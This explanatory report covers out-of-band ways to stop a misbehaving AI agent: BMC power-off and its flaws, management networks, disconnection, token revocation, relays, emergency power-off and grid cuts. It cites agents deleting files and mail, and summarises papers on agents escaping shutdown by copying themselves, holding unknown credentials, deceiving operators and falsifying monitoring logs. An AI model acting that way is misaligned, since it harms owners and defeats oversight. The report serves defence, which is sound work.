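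The team also looked for new flaws in 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers. It used language models for much of the work, which took 38 billion tokens in a month. Most leads did not produce a finding, and the team recorded 396 failed experiments. It confirmed 123 findings and rated 9 of them critical and 14 high. The physical tests covered nine servers from two manufacturers. Much of the evidence therefore comes from analysing firmware code or running it on simulated hardware.

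Most of the vulnerabilities require a valid login to exploit. Four more serious attack chains, affecting three manufacturers' firmware, require no login and give the attacker administrator access. The recurring faults were familiar. Some BMCs failed to track how far a login had progressed. Others let the sender decide whether to apply a security check, shipped with the same secret key in every unit, or mishandled message lengths.

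The final comparison gives these figures:

| | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Exploitable without a credential through flaws already known | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Exploitable without a credential once the new findings are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Disclose a password hash before login | 23,288 (18.6%) | 61,817 (47.4%) |

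The first increase, more than elevenfold, occurred because the study revealed existing flaws, not because the devices became weaker in 2026. The public figure may be too low, because about a fifth of the devices that answered the public scan were decoys set up to attract attackers, and Moore kept them in the total. Without them, the rate would be roughly 29%, about the same as in the internal sample.

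Moore founded runZero, which sells software for finding such devices, and so has a commercial interest in the problem. The team has released its scanner, so others can repeat the measurements. A separate count by the security company Lava is consistent with the team's findings. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, reported that Lava had found more than 36,000 BMCs on the internet with an IPMI flaw known since 2013.

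The last row of the table describes a weakness in IPMI itself. During a login, the BMC sends a value calculated from the account's password before the caller has authenticated. An attacker can record that value and test password guesses against it offline, without causing any failed logins. The specification requires this behaviour, so a firmware update can't fix it without breaking the standard. The remedies are to turn IPMI off or to use a long random password.

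Some owners never change the factory password. Moore recovered it for 694 HPE controllers in use at 84 organisations. Among controllers for which the team had an administrator's hash, it recovered the factory password for 8.6% of the fourth generation, but only one of 4,185 in the fifth and none of 2,342 in the sixth. Newer servers therefore look like the better choice, though the team had thoroughly tested only one of the two kinds of factory password.

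Turning off IPMI leaves Redfish, which has its own flaws. Redfish answered on about twice as many public devices as IPMI did, and runZero's team found flaws in several manufacturers' web interfaces, so updates are essential whichever protocol the owner uses. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists OpenBMC, Supermicro, HPE, Dell, AMI, Raritan, H3C and Fujitsu among the affected suppliers, and advises customers to limit access to trusted addresses while they wait for patches. runZero published the critical OpenBMC login flaws in September 2026 (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*).

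### Attacks on real BMCs

Attackers have used such weaknesses outside the laboratory. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, malware that had been in HPE's fourth-generation iLO controllers since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it, because the BMC keeps its firmware in separate storage. Upgrading that firmware did not remove it either. Moore notes that the implant simulated the upgrade.

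An implant that can fake an upgrade could presumably also fake a power state. A compromised BMC might accept the owner's power-off command, report "Off" and leave the host running. No report describes iLOBleed doing this, but the possibility is a good reason to check the power draw with equipment the BMC doesn't control.

In June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. It let an attacker get past the Redfish login without a password and had the maximum severity score of 10. The US government had first warned about IPMI's design twelve years earlier.

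### When a BMC is independent of the host

Whether a BMC is an out-of-band stop depends on the fault and on whether the host can reconfigure it:

| What has gone wrong | Host channel open | Host channel closed or properly filtered |
|---|---|---|
| The host has hung | Independent | Independent |
| An agent without administrator rights is doing harm | Independent, if the agent has no BMC login | Independent, if the agent has no BMC login |
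| An agent or intruder has administrator rights on the host | Not independent | Independent, unless the BMC has an exploitable flaw that the host can reach |
| An intruder controls the BMC | Not independent | Not independent |

In the third case, an open host channel makes the BMC effectively part of the host, even if the BMC has a private network and a strong password. The owner may still be able to send a power-off command before anyone interferes, but this is unreliable. Closing the channel after an intruder has had administrator rights is not enough, because the intruder may already have added an account or changed the BMC's firmware.

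The BMC's password, like the signing key for an outside timer, must stay out of the agent's reach, so it must not be saved in a script or password manager on the host. An agent that has the password can log in over the network even if KCS is closed.

A power-off through the baseboard management controller (BMC) is a kill signal that the BMC must receive and carry out, so it fails if the BMC has crashed, its network is down or someone has changed its password. An owner who relies on it also needs a way to cut the power without going through the BMC.

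## Separate networks: reaching the machine and cutting the agent off

An owner who is away from the machine needs a network to carry the power-off command, preferably not the one the agent uses. A management network, which carries only traffic for controlling equipment, can do this. The owner can also cut off the agent's connection while the machine keeps running.

### Paths for the owner

The safest design is a physically separate management network with its own switches and cables. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) recommends giving each device a dedicated port on this network and connecting administrators' computers only to this network. On a server that runs an agent, the dedicated port would belong to the baseboard management controller (BMC). A wrong setting on the ordinary network or a flood of traffic from the agent then can't delay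 a stop command. The drawback is the cost of the extra equipment.

A virtual LAN (VLAN) is cheaper than a physically separate network because one switch handles several groups of traffic as if each had its own switch. But the owner's commands still depend on the same switch and settings as the agent's traffic, and often on the same cables. The NSA considers this design less secure because management traffic may leak onto the ordinary network, so it recommends strong encryption. Encryption doesn't make the connection more reliable, though, and one wrong setting on the switch can cut off both groups of traffic at once. Prestwich advises keeping complex parts such as managed switches out of a management network where possible, but a VLAN requires a managed switch.

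The NSA also warns about login and logging servers shared by both networks, a flaw that designers often overlook. An intruder who takes over a shared login server can use it to get into the management network.

If a BMC shares the host's network port, it also shares the cable and the switch port at the other end. Turning off that switch port to isolate the agent also takes the BMC offline, so the owner can no longer use it to power off the machine remotely.

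A serial console is a text connection over a simple cable, and a serial terminal server lets a remote owner reach several of them. A serial console doesn't use the host's network connection, but on most computers the operating system handles the session, so a shutdown command typed there is still in-band. Connecting the cable to a network switch or a remotely controlled power outlet is more useful for stopping an agent. For critical devices, the NSA recommends serial connections or console switches, which prevent a compromised device from reaching others on the management network.

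A cellular link lets the owner reach the management network when the building's internet line is down. Prestwich recommends more than one way into a management network, but notes that each one also has to be protected. The modem should connect to the management network's gateway, because plugging it into the host would give the agent a second route to the internet.

| Path | What it shares with the host's ordinary traffic | What can still block it |
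|---|---|---|
| Physically separate network | Often the building's power and internet line | A failed gateway or internet line |
| VLAN on shared switches | Switches, usually cables, sometimes login servers | A switch fault or a wrong setting |
| Management port shared with the host | Network adapter, cable and switch port | A fault in any of these, or the owner turning off the port |
| Serial console | Nothing as far as the terminal server, which may itself be on the ordinary network | A hung operating system, if the cable leads to the host |
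| Cellular link | Possibly the same telecoms company | An outage at that company, or a weak signal |

Prestwich considers a separate network most worthwhile where people often reconfigure the network equipment, because each change could introduce a mistake. The case is stronger if the agent has permission to change network settings.

### Official guidance on management interfaces

*BOD 23-02*, a June 2023 directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), covers the web pages and login services administrators use to control equipment. Its main rule is that server management interfaces such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC should never be directly reachable from the public internet. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but this rule is sound for anyone. Agencies must fix an exposed interface within 14 days or submit a plan to do so.

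Under CISA's guidance, the interface may be reachable only from inside the organisation's network, only through a jump box (a computer that administrators must log in to first), or only through a separate device that checks each request. CISA wants that check to happen outside the managed device so that it still works if the interface itself has a flaw. Moore's findings about BMC logins, described in the previous section, show why this is necessary.

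The first design keeps out strangers on the internet, but that is not enough for an agent's owner, because the agent is already inside the network and could try to log in to the BMC. CISA accepts a VLAN as sufficient separation, whereas the NSA ranks it below separate cabling. They probably differ because CISA's directive concerns exposure to the internet, while the NSA also considers compromised devices inside the network, which is closer to the problem of a misbehaving agent.

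The NSA also advises keeping at least two computers from which administrators can manage equipment, so the owner can still reach the machine to stop an agent if one computer fails. A 2023 information sheet from the NSA and CISA, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*, advises patching and securing even an unused BMC, because someone may connect it by accident.

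### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected Facebook's entire backbone, the fibre network that joins its data centres. The command was meant to assess the backbone's spare capacity, and the audit tool that should have blocked it had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

The failure then spread to DNS, the internet's address book. Facebook's DNS servers withdraw their own routes from the internet when they can't reach the data centres, because this normally means their connection is faulty. With the backbone gone, they all did so, and nobody could find them even though they were still running. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, an outside engineers' account, says it was as if someone had "pulled the cables" from the data centres.

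Facebook's engineers could not connect remotely either, because their usual access needed the network that had failed and their out-of-band access was down as well. The loss of DNS also broke many of their diagnostic tools. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where strict security made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify even by hand. Employees elsewhere couldn't get into their offices because their digital badges had stopped working, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021). The monitoring company ThousandEyes reported that the outage lasted more than seven hours.

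Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band access failed. One member asked on the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) mailing list whether it had depended on DNS, which is plausible.

The company had long run "storm" drills in which it took a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone and said it would look for ways to do so. It also judged that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. That tradeoff is harder to accept when someone needs access to stop an agent, because the agent may keep doing damage while they get through the doors.

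### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, had a management network when its service failed on 8 July 2022, but that network ran over the equipment it was meant to repair. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the country's telecoms regulator, staff deleted a filter from some of the company's routers at 4:43 am, during an upgrade. Those routers then sent the core routers far more routing information than they could handle, and the core crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service.

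The management network failed with the core. Rogers had no backup links from other companies to its operations centre or other critical remote sites, so staff had to travel to the routers. Most staff also relied on Rogers for phone and internet service, which made it hard to call people in. Staff reached the operations centre 2 hours and 7 minutes after the deletion. Rogers took nearly five hours to send out SIM cards from rival companies.

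Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause and about 26 to restore service. The management network was only one reason for the delay. Rogers had made several changes that night, and its engineers first suspected the wrong one. But they also lacked the error logs from the crashed routers, which they might have gotten much sooner with better access.

Rogers later built a physically separate management network, bought links from other companies for its operations centre and other critical sites, and gave its incident teams backup phones. According to CRTC's *Telecom* (2024), a letter from the regulator, Rogers confirmed that it had carried out all the measures. Xona Partners recommended adding satellite links. It also found that Rogers's emergency drills before the outage had not revealed the lack of backup links or the staff's dependence on Rogers phones.

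Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Neither outage involved an intruder, so they are little evidence about attacks, but they show that even large companies with expert staff can overlook a shared dependency. An agent's owner can do so just as easily. A customer with home broadband and a mobile phone from Rogers would have lost both that morning and had no way to reach a machine at home. The outage would also have cut the agent off from the internet, but not from the files on the machine.

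### Disconnecting the agent

An owner can cut an agent's connection by unplugging the network cable, turning off the switch port it connects to, or blocking the host's traffic at a firewall.

Software can't reconnect an unplugged cable, but the machine may have another connection. Laptops commonly switch to Wi-Fi automatically, and some computers have a second network port or a cellular modem. An owner who plans to rely on unplugging the cable should remove or disable the other connections in advance, preferably in hardware.

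The owner can turn off a switch port remotely and then check its state on the switch, which gives confirmation from outside the host. This works only if the agent does not have the switch's password, and it cuts only the connection through that one cable.

A firewall is more selective and can, for example, block everything except a connection to the owner's monitoring computer. It has to run on a separate device, because an agent with administrator rights can change a firewall on its own host. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the owner may also have to close the existing ones. A firewall between the building and the internet does not stop the host from reaching other machines in the building.

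Remote changes to network equipment can also lock the owner out. Automatic rollback can guard against this by returning a router to its previous settings unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time. Xona Partners found that Rogers had not set up rollback, but Xona was unsure whether it would have helped. An owner who uses rollback when disconnecting an agent has to confirm the change, or the router will reconnect the agent.

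Cutting the Mac mini's network connection would have stopped the deletions in Summer Yue's case, except for those the mail provider had already received, because each command had to travel from the Mac to the provider. If her home router had let her block a device from her phone, she could have done this without running to the Mac.

### When disconnection is better than a power cut

Turning a machine off erases its working memory, which may contain the agent's current instructions, a list of open connections, and programs or keys never saved to disk. Disconnecting the machine instead preserves this evidence long enough for someone to copy it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary US guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, includes collecting evidence and shutting down harmful activity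 in the same stage of a response. The two can conflict because an agent that is still running may overwrite or delete the evidence, so responders should copy the memory quickly.

A machine may also control physical equipment, such as a pump or a heating system. Cutting its power could leave a valve open, whereas if only the network is cut, a control program that doesn't need the network can keep running. But if the agent itself controls the pump, disconnecting the network leaves the agent in control of it.

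Disconnection is also easy to undo, so an owner who only suspects a problem may be more willing to turn off a network port for ten minutes than to cut the power. Some programs will fail when the connection drops, but most of the work on the machine should survive.

### When disconnection does nothing

Cutting the network does not protect files on the machine. If the model runs locally, the agent can keep choosing new actions. If the model runs in a remote data centre, the agent can't get its next instruction, but any command it has already started will run to the end. The file-deleting coding agent could have done its damage offline if it was running a single script.

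Attached devices are equally exposed. An agent can still operate equipment connected by USB or erase a backup drive that is plugged in, though owners tend to think of the drive as separate from the computer.

Disconnecting the machine only postpones some actions. When the connection returns, a mail program may send messages waiting in its outbox, and a file-syncing program may copy local deletions to the cloud. The owner should clear these queues before reconnecting the machine. NIST, NSA and CISA likewise advise verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume.

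### What a local stop leaves running

Disconnecting the machine or cutting its power does not stop work that the agent has already passed to other computers. To stop that work, the owner needs controls that someone else holds. *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 paper by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), provides a useful way to find them. It describes several "intervention levels", from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications. Each level has one or more intervention owners, who have the technical control needed to carry out a shutdown and may not be the technology's developer or owner.

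The actions at each level range from narrow to broad. On a network, someone can block one address or cut connections among many. In a data centre, they can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader actions cause more disruption, so Feldgoise and colleagues suggest asking where the incident is coming from, what least disruptive action will stop it, who controls that action and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. They wrote for policymakers, but an individual dealing with four kinds of leftover can ask the same questions.

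A model hosted by a remote provider normally responds only to requests, so it does nothing more once the agent stops sending them. But some services run long tasks on the provider's computers. Such a task can continue after the owner's machine is shut down or disconnected, and the owner has to cancel it through the provider.

**Jobs already submitted.** Before it is cut off, an agent may have rented a server, scheduled a payment or queued a large batch of emails. These jobs continue because the companies running them have no reason to connect them with a machine that has gone offline. The owner has to cancel each one separately, and can't cancel those that have finished.

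**Access tokens.** An access token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It works from any computer unless the service restricts where it can be used, and it remains valid until it expires or someone revokes it. If a service issued a one-hour token at 5:50 pm and the owner pulled the plug at 6:03, anyone with a copy could use it for another 47 minutes. Some tokens last for months, and changing the account's password does not always cancel them. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revocation may not take effect until the token expires.

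Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, recommends listing an AI system's roles, service accounts, API keys (long-lived codes that identify a program to a service) and delegation tokens before an incident. The owner should store the list off the agent's host, where a power cut would make it unreadable and an intruder could alter it.

**Copies on other machines.** The same agent may be running on other machines, where the owner, an intruder or the agent itself installed it. These copies can be hard to find. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and lists being unable to locate the hardware as one of five ways such an order could fail. An individual owner has less to search, and can start with the machines and cloud accounts that the host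 could log in to. Revoking tokens limits every copy that depends on them, including those the owner hasn't found, but a copy that uses a local model and local files can keep running.

The table applies the CSET questions to these leftovers.

| What is still running | Who controls the stop | Narrow action | Broader action | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task on a model provider's computers | The provider, usually through the owner's account | Cancel the task | Revoke the API key or suspend the account | The provider's usage record stops growing |
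| Submitted job | The company running it | Cancel that job | Suspend all the account's jobs | The company's own job list |
| Valid access token | The service that issued it | Revoke that token | Revoke every token and sign out all sessions | The service rejects the old token |
| Copy on another machine | That machine's owner or hosting company | Stop the program or disconnect the machine | Isolate the whole network or shut down the account's machines | Power or network readings from outside the copy's host |

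Home users can take most of these actions without special equipment, by logging in to their own accounts on a website. This doesn't apply to copies on strangers' machines. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader actions and more coordination between the machines' owners. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

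The order of the steps can matter, because a copy of the agent that still has a valid token can resubmit a job after the owner cancels it. It is better to disconnect the host first, then revoke the tokens, and then cancel the jobs, unless a job is about to do something irreversible, such as sending a payment. The owner should do all this from a device and a login that the agent has never used. Jobs started with a token usually keep running after the owner revokes it, so a rented server may keep working and charging the owner until someone shuts it down.

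## Cutting the power: relays, outlets and emergency power-off

Cutting the power stops a machine even if its baseboard management controller (BMC) has crashed or an intruder has changed every password. An owner can do this at several points between the board and the power station, but the further the cut is from the board, the more likely a battery or generator is to keep the machine running.

| Where the cut happens | What controls it | What it stops | What keeps running |
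|---|---|---|---|
| Internal power supply | The board's power circuit, or a switch on the back of some supplies | The host | The BMC and other standby circuits, unless the owner uses the switch on the back |
| Switched outlet | A button, phone app or network command | Anything that has no other source of power | Anything with a battery or a second power cord |
| Relay or contactor (an electrically operated switch) | Whatever powers its coil | Machines on that circuit | Machines with a battery or a second circuit |
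| Rack distribution unit (a power strip for a rack of servers) | A network login, sometimes a button | One outlet or the whole strip | Servers with a second cord to another unit |
| Battery backup | Its front panel, or a network or USB connection | Everything it feeds, if the owner turns off its output | Everything it feeds, if the owner cuts only its input |
| Room-level emergency power-off | Buttons near the exits | The room's computers and cooling | Laptops, and equipment in other rooms |
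| Utility feed | The utility, or the building's main switch | Equipment with no backup | Equipment with batteries or generators |

### Hold-up time

A desktop or server power supply converts mains electricity to the low voltages the board uses. Partway through the conversion, a large capacitor stores energy at about 390 volts. If the mains fails, this capacitor keeps the machine running for a moment, called the hold-up time, so a brief dip doesn't crash it.

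Texas Instruments gives the energy available as a capacitor falls from voltage V1 to V2 as ½C(V1² − V2²), where C is the capacitance. Dividing this by P, the power the machine draws, gives the hold-up time:

t = C(V1² − V2²)/(2P)

Suppose a 1,000-microfarad capacitor (0.001 farads) feeds a 1-kilowatt load and can fall from 390 to 300 volts before the supply shuts down. The squares of the voltages differ by 62,100, so the capacitor can power the load for 0.001 × 62,100 ÷ 2,000 seconds, or about 31 milliseconds. In that time, the file-deleting coding agent from earlier sections would delete about 15 more files.

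Other supplies give similarly short times. Texas Instruments (2022) describes server supplies that must hold their output for more than 10 milliseconds. Texas Instruments calculates that an extra converter, which lets the capacitor fall to 240 volts, uses 62% of the capacitor's energy. That would extend the time in the example above to 47 milliseconds. Infineon's *Energy buffer circuit for hold-up extension and grid current shaping* (2025) describes an add-on circuit with a similar purpose for AI servers.

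Much longer hold-up times need bulky parts. In an example from TDK-Lambda's *How to increase a power supply's hold-up time*, keeping a 150-watt, 12-volt output running for another 180 milliseconds would take about 4.6 farads of extra output capacitance, which might prevent the supply from switching on.

These delays hardly matter for stopping an agent, but they do when someone unplugs a machine to restart a stuck BMC. If the standby circuits draw only 5 watts, the capacitor in the first example could power them for about 6 seconds, so it is safer to wait half a minute before plugging the machine back in.

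### Relays and contactors

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. A small current through its coil moves metal contacts that carry the mains current. A contactor is a heavier version for larger loads. The coil's circuit is separate from the mains, so a low-voltage wire from a button, timer or small computer can control the power from another room.

The type of relay determines what happens when the coil loses its control signal:

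| Type | What keeps the machine on | When the control signal is lost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally open | Constant current through the coil | The contacts open and the machine stops | A loose wire stops a healthy machine |
| Normally closed | No current through the coil | The contacts stay closed and the machine keeps running | A broken wire disables the stop, and nobody may notice |
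| Latching | Nothing, because the contacts stay where the last pulse put them | The contacts stay in their last position | A broken wire disables the stop here too |

A normally open relay stops the host when the relay loses power or its control signal, a design called de-energise-to-trip. This is usually the best choice for an agent's host if the owner can tolerate an occasional false stop. The control signal has to come from a separate device, because software on the host can keep the relay closed if the signal comes from the host's own USB port.

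A smart plug with a normally open relay may still leave the machine on when the Wi-Fi fails, because the plug's own electronics power the relay's coil and normally keep it in its last state until another command arrives. For a lost connection to stop the machine, the owner needs a controller that opens the relay when keep-alive messages stop arriving.

A normally open relay can fail to cut the power if its contacts weld shut. When a relay switches on a power supply with a discharged capacitor, a surge of current flows for a few milliseconds. The contacts may bounce as they close, and the resulting arc can melt their surfaces together. The relay then can't open, even with no current in its coil.

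Owners can reduce this risk by choosing a relay rated for the surge as well as the running current. Two relays in series are safer, since either can break the circuit. The monitored dual-channel safety relays used in industry also check for a stuck contact. A relay can click without cutting the power, so the owner should confirm that the power is off by measuring the current on the machine's side of the contacts.

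### Switched outlets and distribution units

Summer Yue could have cut the power to her Mac mini from her phone if the Mac had been on a smart plug. The command would have needed her phone's signal, her home network and probably the plug maker's servers, but it would not have passed through the Mac. But an agent that manages the home's smart devices could turn the plug back on, so the plug should have an account that the agent has never used.

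In a server room, a switched rack power distribution unit does the same job. It has a relay for each outlet and a network port for commands, and some models measure the current at each outlet. An owner can use that reading to confirm a stop without relying on the host or its BMC.

These units are small networked computers, and researchers have published flaws in several products that let an attacker bypass the login or run commands. An intruder could switch off healthy servers, restore power to a stopped one, or make a unit show a false reading. The units therefore belong on the management network, with current firmware and passwords kept off the host.

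Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so that the server keeps running if one fails. Turning off one outlet therefore has no effect on the agent. The owner has to have both outlets off at the same time, which requires labelling them correctly beforehand. Clusters that use power fencing, in which one machine cuts another's power, have the same problem.

Some racks also have their own emergency power-off (EPO) button. In *Is an EPO required on each rack*, a 2010 discussion among system administrators, one described a button at the top of each rack that cut power to that rack alone through its power distribution units. Another replied that most people would struggle to reach a button more than two metres up.

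### Laptops and battery backup

A laptop keeps running on its battery when its outlet is switched off. A 50-watt-hour battery holds 180,000 joules, compared with the 31 joules available from the capacitor in the earlier example, and would run a laptop drawing 10 watts for five hours. Few recent laptops have a battery the owner can quickly remove, so holding down the power button is usually the best hardware stop.

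An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps a desktop or server running after wall power is cut, typically for several minutes or more. The stop switch therefore has to go between the UPS and the machine. If it goes between the wall and the UPS, the agent keeps running until the battery is empty.

Many small UPSs also connect to the host by USB and signal the operating system to shut down cleanly before the battery runs out. A hung or compromised host may not respond to the signal. Software on the host may also be able to send commands to the UPS, so an owner should check what the connection allows before relying on the UPS as a kill switch.

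NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes several kinds of backup power in data centres. Centralised UPSs typically supply 2 to 5 megawatts each, while small ones in the racks supply 3 to 4 kilowatts. Their batteries cover brief disturbances or the time a generator takes to start. Another type uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts. A UPS inside a rack is easy to overlook and can keep a server running after someone cuts the circuit to that rack.

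### What a sudden cut does to files

Besides erasing working memory, a power cut can interrupt a write to the disk. Most modern file systems limit the damage by keeping a journal, a log of changes in progress. After a crash, the operating system completes the changes that the journal fully records and discards the rest. This protects the structure of the file system, but a document or database that a program was writing may still be incomplete. The drive can also lose data waiting in its own memory, although some server drives have capacitors that power them long enough to save it.

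When an agent is deleting files, abruptly cutting the power may even save some of them. ext4, a common Linux file system, normally commits its journal to disk every five seconds, so a power cut may undo the most recent deletions, which for the coding agent could be as many as 2,400 files. An orderly shutdown would make those deletions permanent.

Cutting the power can cause damage, so it makes sense to keep backups that the agent can't reach and to shut down normally when nothing urgent is happening. That risk rarely justifies leaving a destructive agent running.

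### When the power comes back

A firmware setting controls whether a machine starts when mains power returns, and owners can misunderstand it. Under the "previous state" option, a machine that was running when it lost power starts again. Macs have a similar option to start up after a power failure.

The switch upstream may have its own setting for what happens after an outage. Suppose an owner turns off a smart plug in the evening and the power fails overnight. If the plug defaults to "on" when power returns and the PC is set to start when it gets power, the agent could be running again before the owner wakes up.

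An owner should therefore set both the plug and the machine to stay off when power returns. Software on the host can't change the plug's setting unless it has access to the plug's account. Once someone reaches the machine, they should unplug it. The drawback of these settings is that an ordinary blackout also leaves the machine off until someone starts it.

### Room-level emergency power-off

An emergency power-off (EPO) system cuts the electricity to a whole computer room, mainly to protect people. EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment* (2006) explains that firefighters can turn off a building's main supply and still find live equipment in the computer room, because the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps it powered. Under the US rules the article describes, the EPO control must disconnect the computers, their dedicated cooling and any UPS in the room,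 including its battery.

The typical emergency power-off circuit uses a normally open pushbutton at each main exit. Pressing the button sends current to a shunt-trip breaker, a circuit breaker with a coil that forces it open. If a wire in this circuit breaks, the button stops working and the room stays powered, whereas a broken wire to a normally open relay cuts the power. Designers accept this so that a loose wire doesn't shut down every server, but someone has to test the circuit.

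A large server may have its own emergency power-off switch. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes one that confines mains power to the server's power compartment. Installers can link it to the room's emergency power-off system so that the room button also disconnects the server's internal battery.

A room's emergency power-off button is a poor routine way to stop one agent because it shuts down every other machine too. The owner needs a switch that affects only the agent's machine. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* reserves the buttons in one server room for danger to people, and tells anyone who sees a hazard to contact staff first if any are available.

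### When US rules require the button

The National Electrical Code, the model wiring rules that US states and cities adopt, does not require an EPO button in every computer room. Under Article 645, an owner may follow less restrictive wiring rules, which allow, for example, flexible conduit that isn't fastened down under a raised floor, but must then provide a way to cut the room's power and cooling. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* says the disconnect compensates for the extra fire risk of that wiring.

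The room must also meet conditions on ventilation, fire-resistant walls, approved equipment and who may enter. An owner who follows the ordinary wiring rules can skip Article 645. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* reports that IT managers dread emergency power-off buttons as single points of failure. In *Data center*, a discussion among electricians, one electrician recommends giving up the article's relaxed wiring rules for this reason.

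Some rooms can omit emergency power-off buttons even if they use the relaxed wiring. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* describes the change that allowed this. The exemption covers systems that must run continuously for reasons such as public safety or business continuity. According to EC&M, the owner needs an approved procedure for cutting the power, qualified staff available at all times, smoke detection, fire suppression and suitable cables under the floor.

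The 2026 edition of the National Electrical Code (NEC) moved the provision that allows relaxed wiring from section 645.4 to 645.5. The disconnect is still a condition of that provision, according to committee text from NFPA, the fire-safety association that publishes the code. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, jar546, a building official, warns against reading the change as a stricter rule. The official admits enforcing the button requirement for years without checking whether it applied, and says no designer ever raised the issue. A home office with ordinary wiring doesn't need an emergency power-off (EPO) button under Article 645, though its owner may still want a switch.

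### Accidental presses

On the evening of 29 August 2021, someone pressed an emergency power-off (EPO) button on a power distribution unit at the New York subway's control centre. The button's protective plastic cover was missing. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that about half the subway system stopped.

The utility's supply had dipped at 8:25 pm, and some mechanical equipment at the centre stopped soon afterwards. The dip lasted only milliseconds and could not explain the failure by itself, according to Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button*. The button cut the power at 9:06. Staff did not reset the breakers until 10:30, and all systems were back at 11:15. One of the two engineering firms that investigated blamed the delay on poorly organised maintenance and the lack of a proper power-monitoring system. A stop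 device should therefore show clearly that someone has used it, or staff may waste time looking for a different fault.

According to TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button*, accidental presses of the emergency power-off button have historically been a major cause of data centre outages, usually because someone mistook it for a door release. It recommends clear labels and a lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm.

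Covers can cause trouble too. Finch (2016), in *Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!*, replied to a story about a technician whose backpack knocked the cover off a switch and who then pressed the switch while putting the cover back. Finch's workplace had fitted a cover after an accident, but the cover was actually a latch for holding the switch down. They discovered this when someone tried to show how hard the switch now was to press by accident.

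### Why cutting the grid may not stop a data centre

The utility is at the far end of the supply. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds, and nearby data centres moved about 1,500 megawatts of load onto their backup systems. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, found that the customers' own equipment had switched the load and that the utility had not disconnected any of them.

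Many of those data centres switch to backup power after a set number of voltage dips, typically three within a minute, and stay on it until someone manually returns them to the grid. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a line fault in Northern Virginia led data centres to disconnect about 3,800 megawatts of demand and switch to their own generation, according to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States. The first wave of disconnections raised the grid's voltage, which triggered a second. New rules may make data centres stay connected through minor faults, but would not remove their backup generators. The US government sometimes relies on those generators. During a heatwave that July, the Energy Department told data centres to use them to leave more grid power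 for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Backup power is one reason for the pessimism of the October 2026 Brown University paper on rogue AI, which the previous section introduced. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. They place a grid cut last on a ladder of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly:

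| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer or deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It holds credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on equipment the developer doesn't control |
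| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network and hosting companies | One missed connection is enough to defeat the cut |
| 6 | Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

A capable system could cause several of these failures at once by deceiving its operators or falsifying their monitoring data. The paper's main example is an agent at a shared data centre that breaks into hundreds of organisations while sending its owner false logs.

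Colgan and colleagues conclude that a grid cut is "at best a weak backstop". If the companies involved refuse to act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts. US electricity law makes no provision for suddenly disconnecting a site to stop an AI agent, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), and a court order might take long enough for the agent to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system without settling how to do it.

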